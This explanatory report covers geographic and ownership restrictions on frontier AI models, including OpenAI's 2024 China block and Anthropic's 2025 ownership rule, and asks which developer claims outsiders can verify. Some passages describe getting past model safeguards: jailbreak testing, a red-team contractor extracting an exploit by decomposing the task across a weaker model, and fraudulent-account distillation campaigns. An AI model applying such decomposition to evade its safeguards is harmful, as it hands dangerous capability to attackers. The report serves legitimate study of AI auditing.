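# Geographic restrictions on frontier AI models and who can check developers' claims

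## What access a scientist needs to check a developer's claim

Geographic restrictions on frontier AI models are rules about which countries, companies and nationalities may use the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers and governments each write some of these rules. Most arguments over them concern trade and security, but they also affect science. Developers publish claims about what their models can do and how safe they are, and a researcher who cannot use a model cannot test those claims directly.

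Developers publish many of those claims in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. A typical example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September and more than 200 pages long. Anthropic, an American company, ran most of the tests in-house. Fable and Mythos are the same model, with identical weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they have different safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Fable is open to the general public and blocks much work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos blocks less and is available only to people and organisations Anthropic has vetted. The company kept this arrangement for the next version in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

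### How outsiders reach a model

The simplest form of access is a consumer app, such as claude.ai, where a user types a question and reads the answer. The developer starts every conversation with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions to the model, so the user is testing the finished product rather than the model alone.

The API is the paid programming interface through which outsiders send a model large numbers of queries. Researchers can write their own system prompt or leave it out, repeat a question a thousand times, and connect the model to tools. Most of the developer's filters still apply.

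Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A person with the weights can run the model without the developer, study its internal activity, retrain it and remove its refusals. Anthropic does not offer Claude's weights for download.

Under trusted access, a developer releases a model only to organisations it has approved. Anthropic runs two such schemes for Mythos, one for the life sciences and one for cybersecurity. A developer may also invite an outside body to test a model before release, sometimes using a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

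Specialists in AI auditing sort access by depth. With black-box access, the tester sends queries and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and often the ability to retrain it on the tester's own data. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that what the developer tells the tester about the model and how long the tester gets matter as much as depth. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had about a week.

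*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more, because white-box access lets them mount stronger attacks and retrain the model, and reading the developer's internal documents helps them design better tests. The access a tester needs depends on the claim, so the two positions are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest.

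### A benchmark score

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a set of 66 tasks in which a model works at a command line on problems in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proof. Anthropic reported 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. The Fable 5.1 figure averages 15 attempts at each task, or 990 runs in all, with a standard error between 1.6 and 2 percentage points. That many runs are impractical by hand in a chat window, but a scientist with API access could do them given enough money and time. The benchmark's public leaderboard gives some idea of how reliable such figures are. It lists an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, at 51.8%, where Anthropic measured 52.3%, and Fable 5 at 44.5%, where Anthropic measured 42.0%. Anthropic attributes both differences to noise.

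A scientist can therefore check Fable's score through the API, but not Mythos's. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the 5.1-point gap between the two to cybersecurity filters that are triggered by tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If the two sets of runs are treated as independent, the gap is about two standard errors, so it is probably real, but the evidence is not overwhelming. An outsider would need access to both versions to settle the matter.

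Rerunning a test cannot resolve every doubt about a score. ArXivMath is a test of 49 research-level mathematics problems, which its makers drew from the abstracts of papers posted in June 2026. The training data for Mythos 5.1 extend into the same month, and Anthropic has not ruled out that the model saw some of those abstracts. A scientist with access to Mythos could reproduce the reported 91.33% exactly and still not know whether it did. Only information about the training data would help. For a physics benchmark called CritPt, Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements and reported results on this internal version, so a rerun on the original problems would be a different test.

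An API user also has to ask which model is answering, because Fable hands some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 came back in July after a suspension, many users were convinced that Anthropic had made it worse. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group with ordinary access needed one day to find that the weights were the same and that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Earlier, when Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic had built it to silently limit its help with requests about developing frontier language models. After an outcry, which the programmer Simon Willison followed on his blog, the company apologised and promised to make the limit visible, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 has a changelog entry about it from 11 June. Anyone who benchmarked Fable 5 on that kind of work in its first days may have measured a weakened model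 without knowing it.

### A refusal rate

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's answers to plainly harmful requests did not assist with the harm 94.67% of the time through the API with no system prompt, and 99.53% of the time on claude.ai. The model therefore failed on about one request in 19 through the API and one in 213 on claude.ai.

The app is fine for spot checks. If a user gets instructions for causing serious harm from it, that one conversation is evidence, whatever the average failure rate is. But the app is poorly suited to measuring that rate. At Anthropic's figure, a person who typed a hundred harmful requests into the app would have about a 60% chance of seeing no failures, and would learn very little from that result. To estimate the rate and compare it across subjects and languages, a tester needs the API.

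Even then, the outsider measures something slightly different, because their requests go through real-time production filters that Anthropic left out of its tests. Anthropic also used its own prompts and graded strictly. In one case, the model declined to give an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer, and Anthropic counted such answers against it. Another grader might well have passed some of them. A scientist can therefore test the claim with fresh prompts, but would also need Anthropic's prompts and grading instructions to reproduce the number.

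The results may also depend on the tester's account. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity tests using jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that it assesses as higher risk. A researcher who sends only jailbreaks looks much like a higher-risk user, and could therefore measure a more cautious system than ordinary users get.

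Public access is also enough to test claims about how well safeguards resist attack, because those claims concern the public version of the model with its safeguards on. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working software exploits out of Fable 5.1. It got none from Fable alone, but in four sessions it obtained one by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the dangerous steps. This method doesn't require a privileged version of the model, so a competent group with an ordinary API account could try the same, provided the developer tolerated the traffic.

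### A dangerous capability

A scientist needs different access to check claims about what a model could do without safeguards. Working with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 crashes found in Firefox 147, in 50 categories, and asked it to turn them into working attacks. The model worked in a container with the browser's JavaScript engine but without some of the browser's other defences. A full success meant reading a secret file and copying it elsewhere. With five attempts per category, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5.

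The public cannot check that figure with Fable. Anthropic's filters fired consistently across all its cyber capability tests, and when they fire, Fable 5.1 falls back to Opus 4.8 on most interfaces. An outsider who reran the Firefox test through the public API would get a score for the wrong model. Checking the figure would require at least access to Mythos with its cyber safeguards relaxed, but on the day Anthropic published the figure, its verification programme for cybersecurity did not yet include Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's customers were in much the same position when GPT-6 Astra launched. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the model scored 100% on an exploit-writing benchmark, but OpenAI blocked exploit creation and planned to open advanced work to trusted users later.

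Even trusted access is not enough to check some claims. When Anthropic had experts probe the model's usefulness for biological and chemical weapons, they generally worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because refusals make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks later, also used a helpful-only variant to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. Claims that a model *cannot* do something are even harder to check, because one success refutes them but repeated failures may only mean that the tester prompted the model badly. Charnock and colleagues point out that retraining a model on chosen data gives a more reliable upper bound on its abilities than questioning it does.

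Part of such a claim is a judgement that no access to the model can test. Anthropic concluded that neither Mythos 5.1 nor its successor had crossed the company's second threshold for biological and chemical weapons, the point at which a model could replace scarce world-class experts. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the conclusion about the successor but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed it.

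### Who imposes a limit, and what it turns on

Any of these routes can close. The developer can close one through its own terms, for example by listing the countries it serves, and so can the law of the developer's home country. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page from the software vendor Bike4Mind, records that access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US directive under export controls, the national rules that require a government licence to send a technology abroad or share it with foreign nationals. The law where the user lives can also close a route, often indirectly, when it places duties on the developer and the developer launches late there or not at all. That law can also widen access. For example, the EU's code calls for the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access.

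When a restriction blocks a scientist's access, whom to ask for an exception depends on who imposed it. A developer can exempt a university laboratory from its own terms but not from orders from the developer's government.

Limits also differ in whether they depend on a user's location, ownership, nationality or presence on an approved list. A user who passes one test may fail another. A Chinese citizen writing a doctorate in Toronto passes a location test that admits Canada but may fail a nationality test. A Berlin company with a Chinese parent passes a location test but fails an ownership test, even if every employee is German. Location limits are probably the easiest to evade, and unofficial resale services known as shadow APIs exist partly to get around them. Under an approved list, even a scientist whose location and nationality are permitted has no access until someone adds their name.

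Which of a developer's claims scientists can check depends on which restriction applies to them. Researchers in a country that is not on the developer's list can't use the app or the API, so they can't check even a benchmark score. A laboratory in a listed country can use both, but unless it is also on the approved list, it can't test the upper limit of the model's capabilities.

### Why the tester's country matters

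Suppose a laboratory in California can check everything. Does it matter that one in Nairobi or Tehran cannot?

Charnock and colleagues argue that outside testing builds trust because outsiders have no clear conflict of interest and because the developer cannot then pick its best runs. They have companies in mind, but the same reasoning applies to governments. The US government's model-testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, and the government has an interest in how American models sell abroad and in what becomes public about their military uses. Testers in London or Delhi also answer to governments with interests of their own, but because those interests differ, their agreement with American testers is stronger evidence than agreement among American testers alone.

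Language is a more practical reason. Anthropic ran its refusal tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and the headline rate pools all seven. The tests did not include Spanish, Swahili or Persian. Anthropic notes that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. Persian speakers are best placed to notice if a model refuses to explain something in English but explains it in Persian, and many of them live where official access is hardest to get.

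When experts from many countries write a joint report on what AI can do, those from excluded countries have to trust figures from people who had access to the models. That trust may be justified, but it is an awkward basis for agreeing on anything expensive.

Some claims, however, need only one competent tester who is independent of the developer. If one laboratory reruns Terminal-Bench and publishes its logs, a second rerun in another country adds little beyond a smaller error bar. A working Firefox exploit is even easier to check, because anyone with the right version of the browser can run it without access to the model. When safeguards are off, each extra tester also adds another place from which dangerous material or trade secrets could leak.

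That argument is strong for results that others can verify mechanically but much weaker for results that rest on expert judgement, because experts can disagree. On Anthropic's own chemistry panel, two experts rated the help that Mythos 5.1 gave as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while a third, using the same scale, rated it zero.

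## OpenAI's 2024 API block for China and other unsupported countries

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, keeps a supported-countries list of places where people may use its services. Mainland China and Hong Kong have never been on it, but after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, developers in both places often managed to use OpenAI's models through the API. In July 2024 OpenAI began enforcing the restriction by blocking that traffic.

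### From warning emails to a block

Some Chinese users opened an account through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country, and then created API keys, the passwords that a program sends with each request. Lu reported in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* that they did not always need the VPN after that. The ChatGPT website blocked Chinese addresses, but in the year before the API block, developers could often call the API directly from China, with occasional failures. Access from Hong Kong was also uneven. Jackson, who was testing the API there for a business, wrote on OpenAI's user forum that the API had worked until the day of the post, while the website needed a VPN. In another thread, *API geo blocked in particular countries?*, a user reported that a key failed over a Hong Kong connection.

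In late June 2024 OpenAI warned developers by email that it would start blocking traffic from unsupported places on 9 July. Screenshots of the email spread on Chinese social media. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024), a spokeswoman confirmed on 25 June that the company was taking "additional steps to block API traffic" from regions it does not support. The block began on schedule. *OpenAI's cut of China's access to its API service* (2024), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that OpenAI's list of supported places had 188 countries and regions that day, but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. Russia, Iran and North Korea were also missing.

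OpenAI did not say why it was acting then. ABC News' *Hong Kong is testing out its own ChatGPT-style tool* noted that it also had not explained why it excluded particular territories. Outsiders proposed many reasons, including misuse. In February 2024 OpenAI had closed the accounts of five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and in May it reported that it had disrupted covert influence campaigns. But The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* mentions Israel among the sources of those campaigns, and Israel is on OpenAI's list of supported countries, so misuse alone can't explain which countries OpenAI excluded.

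Pressure from Washington may have contributed to the block. Lu points to a proposed rule that would have made cloud companies verify foreign customers and a bill that would have let the government control exports of AI models. Neither was in force. US sanctions law probably explains some of the other omissions from the list, but it did not require OpenAI to leave out China. Global Times suggested that the cost of complying with China's data laws and a shortage of computing power may have been factors. Its evidence for the shortage was that ChatGPT's answers had been getting shorter.

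Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is a more plausible motive, because OpenAI has since complained about it. Lu also raised a related attack called model extraction, in which someone reconstructs part of a model from its answers. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had recovered one layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. There was little evidence that foreign adversaries were doing the same. The block also hinders outside research like Carlini's. He found a weakness by querying the API, and after July 2024 a researcher in Beijing could no longer do that kind of work through OpenAI's own service without evading the block.

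### How the block works and whom it catches by accident

OpenAI checks location at several points. Each request comes from a network address, which usually reveals the country of the machine that sent it. OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* describes a check when someone opens an account or creates an API key. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, anyone who pays with a method from outside the supported countries will lose access. The company may also suspend accounts for offering access in an unsupported place, so a professor in Sydney who shares a key with a collaborator in Shanghai risks having her own account suspended.

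A network address identifies a machine, so it is a poor guide to who is using the model. Requests that a Shanghai laboratory sends through a rented server in Singapore appear to come from Singapore. According to a machine-written digest attached to Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024), Chinese developers with overseas servers noticed no immediate effect. Global Times cited a Beijing fund manager who suggested that Chinese AI companies could open branches where OpenAI was available. Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule closed off that option for its own models.

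The same weakness produces false alarms. The Decoder describes a developer who received the warning email and wanted to block the offending traffic, but had separate API keys for different projects and couldn't tell which one was responsible. After repeated inquiries, OpenAI's support team said that the requests came from China or Hong Kong. They made up about 5% of the traffic, and the apparent cause was a Cloudflare worker, a small program that the network company Cloudflare usually runs in a data centre near the user. A program written in Europe can therefore contact OpenAI from Hong Kong if a visitor to the website is nearby. A research group that runs a public demonstration this way could get the same email even if it had no Chinese members.

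Travellers can also lose access, as a Canadian professor might during a conference in Beijing. OpenAI acknowledges that the error can persist after they return home, and advises them to clear their browser's cookies.

### How much of the loss came from China's side

China also restricts foreign models. In February 2023, regulators told technology companies including Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT to the public, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Lu cites. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* notes that the state has also long blocked the app. Since August 2023, national rules have required many public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The rules exempt universities, institutes and companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China.

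The Chinese government and OpenAI both blocked ChatGPT in China, so lifting one restriction would have changed little for someone in Shanghai who wanted to use it. A start-up with a consumer app built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had a serious problem with Chinese law whatever OpenAI did. But a laboratory did not need to register anything to send GPT-4 ten thousand test questions. If developers could call the API from China without a VPN, the state's network filter was not reliably stopping them, so the laboratory's loss of access in July 2024 was mostly OpenAI's doing.

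In Hong Kong, OpenAI's block is easier to distinguish from Chinese government filtering, because the mainland's network filter does not cover the city. One user in *API geo blocked in particular countries?* complained that OpenAI was responsible for the block there, not the Hong Kong or Chinese governments, which seems right.

In mainland China, it is less clear how much of the restriction comes from OpenAI and how much from the Chinese government. No one appears to have measured this, and the government could still filter API traffic if OpenAI lifted its block.

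### The Azure route

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer at the time, also sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and did not block customers in China. On 25 June 2024, the day many Chinese developers learned of OpenAI's block, Microsoft's official account on the Chinese messaging app WeChat published a step-by-step guide to moving from OpenAI to Azure. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won't Follow OpenAI in Blocking China's Access to AI Models* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the service had not changed. Microsoft gave the same assurance about Hong Kong in South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*. Customers in mainland China and Hong Kong used models running in data centres elsewhere.

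Lu found that the application was fairly easy and required company details or a work email address. Some customers reported using OpenAI's models to train their own, which Microsoft said broke its terms. Lu attributes the difference between the two companies to incentives, because Microsoft had sales targets for China and OpenAI did not.

Microsoft restricted access through Azure within months. Yicai Global's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China* reported that individuals on the mainland would lose the service on 21 October 2024, while enterprise customers would keep it. Feng's *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* reported that Microsoft cited local regulatory requirements, which suggests that the change came from Chinese rules rather than from OpenAI. A doctoral student with a personal subscription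 thus lost the last official route. A university could presumably apply as an enterprise if its administration were willing.

Even for those who can use it, Azure is an imperfect substitute for OpenAI's own API. Microsoft applies its own content filters to the models by default, so a refusal rate measured on Azure reflects both Microsoft's safeguards and OpenAI's. This hardly matters for a mathematics benchmark.

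The best-documented users of the route are very large companies. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Makes Big AI Inroads in China by Selling OpenAI Models* (2026) reported in June that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had generally been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years and was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. Microsoft was otherwise shrinking in China. AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that at least 15 Microsoft branch offices and joint ventures had shut in five years, and that the company stayed because it earned good money from Chinese companies that need Western technology for their overseas operations.

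The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* (November 2026) reported advanced talks over additional spending, mostly on OpenAI models. *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) said OpenAI had been complaining to Microsoft for months that Chinese firms were distilling its models, although the report did not accuse ByteDance of this. John Moolenaar, chair of the US House committee on China, publicly opposed the sale in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026) covered the questions that followed in Congress.

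If OpenAI meant the 2024 block to prevent distillation, the block worked poorly. The companies best able to train a rival model could buy access from Microsoft, while an independent researcher with a few hundred dollars could not. According to an October 2026 report, two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were still training new models on the outputs of GPT-6 Astra.

### Offers from Chinese developers

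Chinese AI companies immediately began courting customers affected by the block. Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up, announced what Chen's *Tech war* describes as a special migration plan, with training courses and 150 million free tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies bill usage. Of those, 50 million were for its main model, GLM-4, and the rest for a lighter version. Alibaba offered 22 million tokens for its Qwen models. Baidu called its service "the hometown cloud" and made its flagship model free for the first time. Tencent, SenseTime, Moonshot and several others had their own packages.

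These offers were useful to companies with products to keep running. One Chinese technology outlet estimated that domestic models could replace OpenAI's in 80% of common uses, though Lu could not find out how it reached that figure. Developers on social media were not convinced. Many of them had been putting up with VPNs and unreliable connections to use OpenAI's models, which suggests they saw a real gap in quality.

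Free use of GLM-4 doesn't help a scientist study GPT-4, and it isn't enough to test claims that compare the two models. When Zhipu released GLM-4 in January 2024, it said the model could reach 90% of GPT-4's capability. Anyone who wanted to test that claim had to run both models on the same tasks, so the block also made it harder for Chinese scientists to check Chinese companies' claims about their own models.

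### What Chinese scientists can test in 2026

OpenAI's list of countries and territories with API access barely changed between July 2024 and June 2026. It had 188 entries on both dates and still excluded mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. Researchers in Hong Kong therefore may not use the API, although those in Kabul may. Neither the list nor the December version of OpenAI's rules on unsupported countries contains an exemption for universities or research.

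The documented effects of the block are almost entirely commercial. Chen reported that it could hurt Chinese companies building on OpenAI's models. Developers told Global Times that they expected little damage, because OpenAI had never officially served China and firms could switch to domestic models or to Azure. Neither account mentions a study that a scientist had to abandon. This is weak evidence that the block did not harm research, because the reporters were mostly asking about the AI industry and there is usually little record of experiments that were never run.

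The harm to research can only be inferred from the rules. A scientist in Wuhan can query GPT-6 Astra through a VPN, but OpenAI may suspend the account halfway through a thousand-run benchmark. Reporting this access method in a paper would also mean admitting to breaking OpenAI's terms. Unofficial resale services remove the need for an account, but researchers who use them can't be sure which model is answering.

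In August 2025, however, OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a permissive licence, and Chinese scientists can examine them in full. OpenAI's location checks don't apply to a model running on a laboratory's own computers, so a group in China has deeper access to these two models than an ordinary API customer in California has to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had retrained the larger model for misuse and concluded that even this version stayed below the company's "High" threshold for dangerous capability in biology and cybersecurity. A group in Beijing with enough hardware and expertise can attempt the same retraining to check that conclusion.

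The Beijing group can check less of what OpenAI wrote about the model's performance. OpenAI described gpt-oss-120b as nearly equal to o4-mini, one of its closed models, on core reasoning tests, and fully checking that comparison requires access to both. Findings about gpt-oss also do not transfer to OpenAI's later closed models, which have different weights and safeguards. To test the refusal rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, the group would need the API. The nearest official substitute is an enterprise contract with Microsoft, whose filters would interfere with the test.

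## Anthropic's 2025 exclusion of Chinese-controlled organisations

On 4 September 2025 Anthropic went further than OpenAI's location-based block by also restricting customers based on their ownership. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars an organisation from using Claude, wherever it operates, if its ownership puts it under the control of a jurisdiction where Anthropic does not offer its products. The ban includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such jurisdictions.

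Claude had never been available in mainland China, but Anthropic complained that companies from restricted regions still gained access, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, drawing on the Financial Times, mentions a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore and says the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. It also reports that the ban covers customers who use Claude through a cloud service. Chinese enterprises therefore had no cloud route to Claude like the one Azure gave them to OpenAI's models.

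Anthropic's exclusion was new in restricting access based on ownership. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI had blocked China 14 months earlier. In Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, the lawyer Nicholas Cook more carefully called it the first "formal, public prohibition of this kind" by a major US AI company.

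The announcement is mostly about China, but its wording applies to every place missing from Anthropic's list. That list, *Where can I access Claude?*, includes Congo (Brazzaville) but not the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo. A Brussels laboratory majority-owned from Kinshasa therefore seems to be in the same position as one majority-owned from Beijing, though nobody has made a security case against the first.

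### Counting to 50%

Suppose a technology company in Shenzhen owns 55% of a holding company in Singapore, which in turn owns 60% of a laboratory there. The laboratory's Singaporean founders own the other 40%.

One method follows majority stakes up the chain. The Shenzhen company owns a majority of the holding company, so the holding company's whole 60% stake in the laboratory counts as Chinese, and the laboratory loses access. The other method multiplies the stakes. The Shenzhen company's share of the laboratory is then 0.60 × 0.55 = 33%, well under the limit. It would need more than 83.3% of the holding company for the laboratory to exceed the limit.

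Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify a method. The choice of method probably doesn't matter in this example, because the 50% test is only one instance of a broader ban on control, and the Shenzhen company can outvote everyone else at both levels.

If the holding company owned only 40% of the laboratory and the founders owned 60%, the Chinese share would be 40% by the first method and 22% by the second. Both are below 50%, so the laboratory would probably keep its access. It might still lose access if the holding company had the right to appoint most of the directors, since that could amount to control. A second Chinese investor with 15% would also make the outcome less clear, because the combined stake would be 55%. The announcement refers to "companies" in the plural, which hints that Anthropic adds stakes together, but it does not state this explicitly. The US Treasury applies its own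 50% test under sanctions law and has published guidance on both indirect and combined stakes, whereas Anthropic's announcement contains nothing similar.

The rule is also unclear about individual owners. The 50% test in the 2025 text mentions only companies, but Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) summarises the rules in force in November 2026 as covering firms in which "people or organizations" from unsupported regions hold a controlling stake. If a Chinese citizen who has lived in Singapore for twenty years owns a laboratory there outright, the laboratory's access depends on whether "from" refers to citizenship or residence.

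### Universities, joint institutes and Chinese nationals

An ownership test is hard to apply to universities, because most have no shareholders. Universities in mainland China, including joint campuses such as NYU Shanghai, are excluded by their location anyway. Xiamen University Malaysia is harder to classify. It is the overseas campus of a Chinese state university, which presumably controls it, so the general ban seems to apply even if the 50% test for companies does not.

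How the wording applies to a joint institute depends on how the institute is set up. If a Chinese company funds a research centre inside a British university, the centre is usually not a separate legal entity and the grant gives the company no shares, so Anthropic has little reason under the wording to exclude it. If a Chinese and a British university each own half of a joint company, the Chinese stake does not exceed the 50% threshold, and the outcome again depends on who has control.

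The 2025 announcement does not mention nationality, so nothing in it excludes a Chinese doctoral student at the University of Toronto. According to Meduza, the rules also bar employees of companies registered in an unsupported region, even while those employees are in a supported one. If "companies" includes universities, a professor from Tsinghua University in Beijing would be barred from using Claude while on sabbatical in Toronto.

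Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the regional policy part of the contract and allow Anthropic to suspend a customer it reasonably believes to be in breach. A laboratory that wrongly assumes it is eligible could therefore lose access in the middle of a study.

### The security argument

Anthropic's reason for looking at ownership rather than location is that laws in authoritarian countries can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. A subsidiary in Singapore can't easily refuse its parent. This reasoning is plausible, but how much it matters depends on what the user has to hand over. API customers can pass on only Claude's answers and whatever they have built with them. A company that has used Claude to search for software vulnerabilities might have something an intelligence service would want, but a laboratory that has run a mathematics benchmark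 has only answers to public questions.

Anthropic also fears that Chinese-controlled companies will use Claude to develop products that end up serving the military. Semafor cites Wall Street Journal reporting that many companies are helping China's army adopt advanced technology, in areas ranging from underwater drones to real-time combat decisions. The reporting supports the general worry that commercial technology will reach the army, but it isn't evidence that the army has used Claude.

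Distillation got one sentence in the 2025 announcement and became the main public argument in 2026. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

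DeepSeek's prompts allegedly asked Claude to write out reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces worked examples for another model to learn from. Other prompts allegedly had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. DeepSeek could then use the grades as the reward signal in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

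Anthropic argues that distillation is a security risk because a distilled model acquires some of Claude's abilities but probably not its safeguards. If the developer then publishes the weights, nobody can take them back. Anthropic also argues that distillation weakens US export controls on chips, because it lets Chinese developers catch up without doing all the training themselves.

Outsiders can check some of this. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and measure how often it helps with harmful requests, although a bad result would not prove that distillation was the cause. The accusations are much harder to check because Anthropic published a summary of its evidence rather than the logs. It based them on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. Anthropic also claimed that the rapid progress of Chinese developers depends "in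 significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges is not enough to support that claim without an estimate of how much each model gained from them. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the exchanges.

Fortune (2026) raised the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's contract partly answers this by forbidding all customers, including American ones, to train competing models on Claude. Distillation by a Chinese company would therefore break the terms even without the ownership rule. The rule lets Anthropic refuse the company at the start instead of having to catch the distillation later.

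### Objections to the rule, and replies

Neither the 2025 announcement nor the commercial terms make an exception for safety research. If a team at a Chinese-owned company in Singapore wants to measure how often Claude gives dangerous chemistry advice, it faces the same rule as a team that wants to copy the model. *Claude封号简史*, TMTPost's Chinese-language history of Claude account bans, recounts a February 2025 interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that companies could offer China AI through an API for work such as drug development and energy production, while restricting military uses. The September rule does not distinguish between uses in this way.

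Anthropic could limit abuse of an exception for a few foreign safety groups by vetting them individually, as it already does with organisations that use Mythos, its less restricted model. Abuse is a real concern, since Anthropic reported that people most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up schemes to set up fraudulent accounts, and it tightened verification for all three. A useful refusal test needs perhaps a few thousand queries, a tiny fraction of the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, so a cap at that level would deal with most of the worry about distillation. A government could still demand the results, but the group would intend to publish the refusal rate anyway.

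Another complaint is that the rule excludes critics along with competitors. Chinese developers have the skill to spot an inflated score in a Claude system card and a commercial reason to look for one. They are also the people Anthropic has publicly accused. Defenders of the rule can answer that many potential critics remain. A university in Delhi can rerun Claude's benchmarks and compare Claude's outputs with those of open-weight Chinese models to look for signs of copying. This is a good answer for claims that someone with API access can test, but few academic groups will spend their budget on catching a company in a two-point exaggeration, whereas a rival might.

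The rule has also failed to keep rivals out. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes reports that Ant Group and ByteDance used overseas entities and cloud services to reach Claude. *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (The News International, 2026) adds that Anthropic accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of a very large distillation campaign in mid-June.

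When Anthropic announced the rule, an executive told the Financial Times that it would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. According to TMTPost, Anthropic's listing prospectus disclosed that 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whom it later found to have broken its policies or terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. TMTPost treats it as obvious that Chinese users supplied a good part of this, but the figure can't measure Chinese evasion because it covers every kind of violation and isn't broken down by country.

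Even though companies can evade the rule, it can reasonably be defended as a way to slow them down. Evasion costs money, and a company that relies on it may lose its accounts at a bad moment. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But losing an account is harder on scientists, because a company can replace it and carry on more easily than a researcher who has to publish her methods. The rule therefore probably excludes careful researchers more effectively than it excludes the developers it was meant for.

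### Detection and identity checks in 2026

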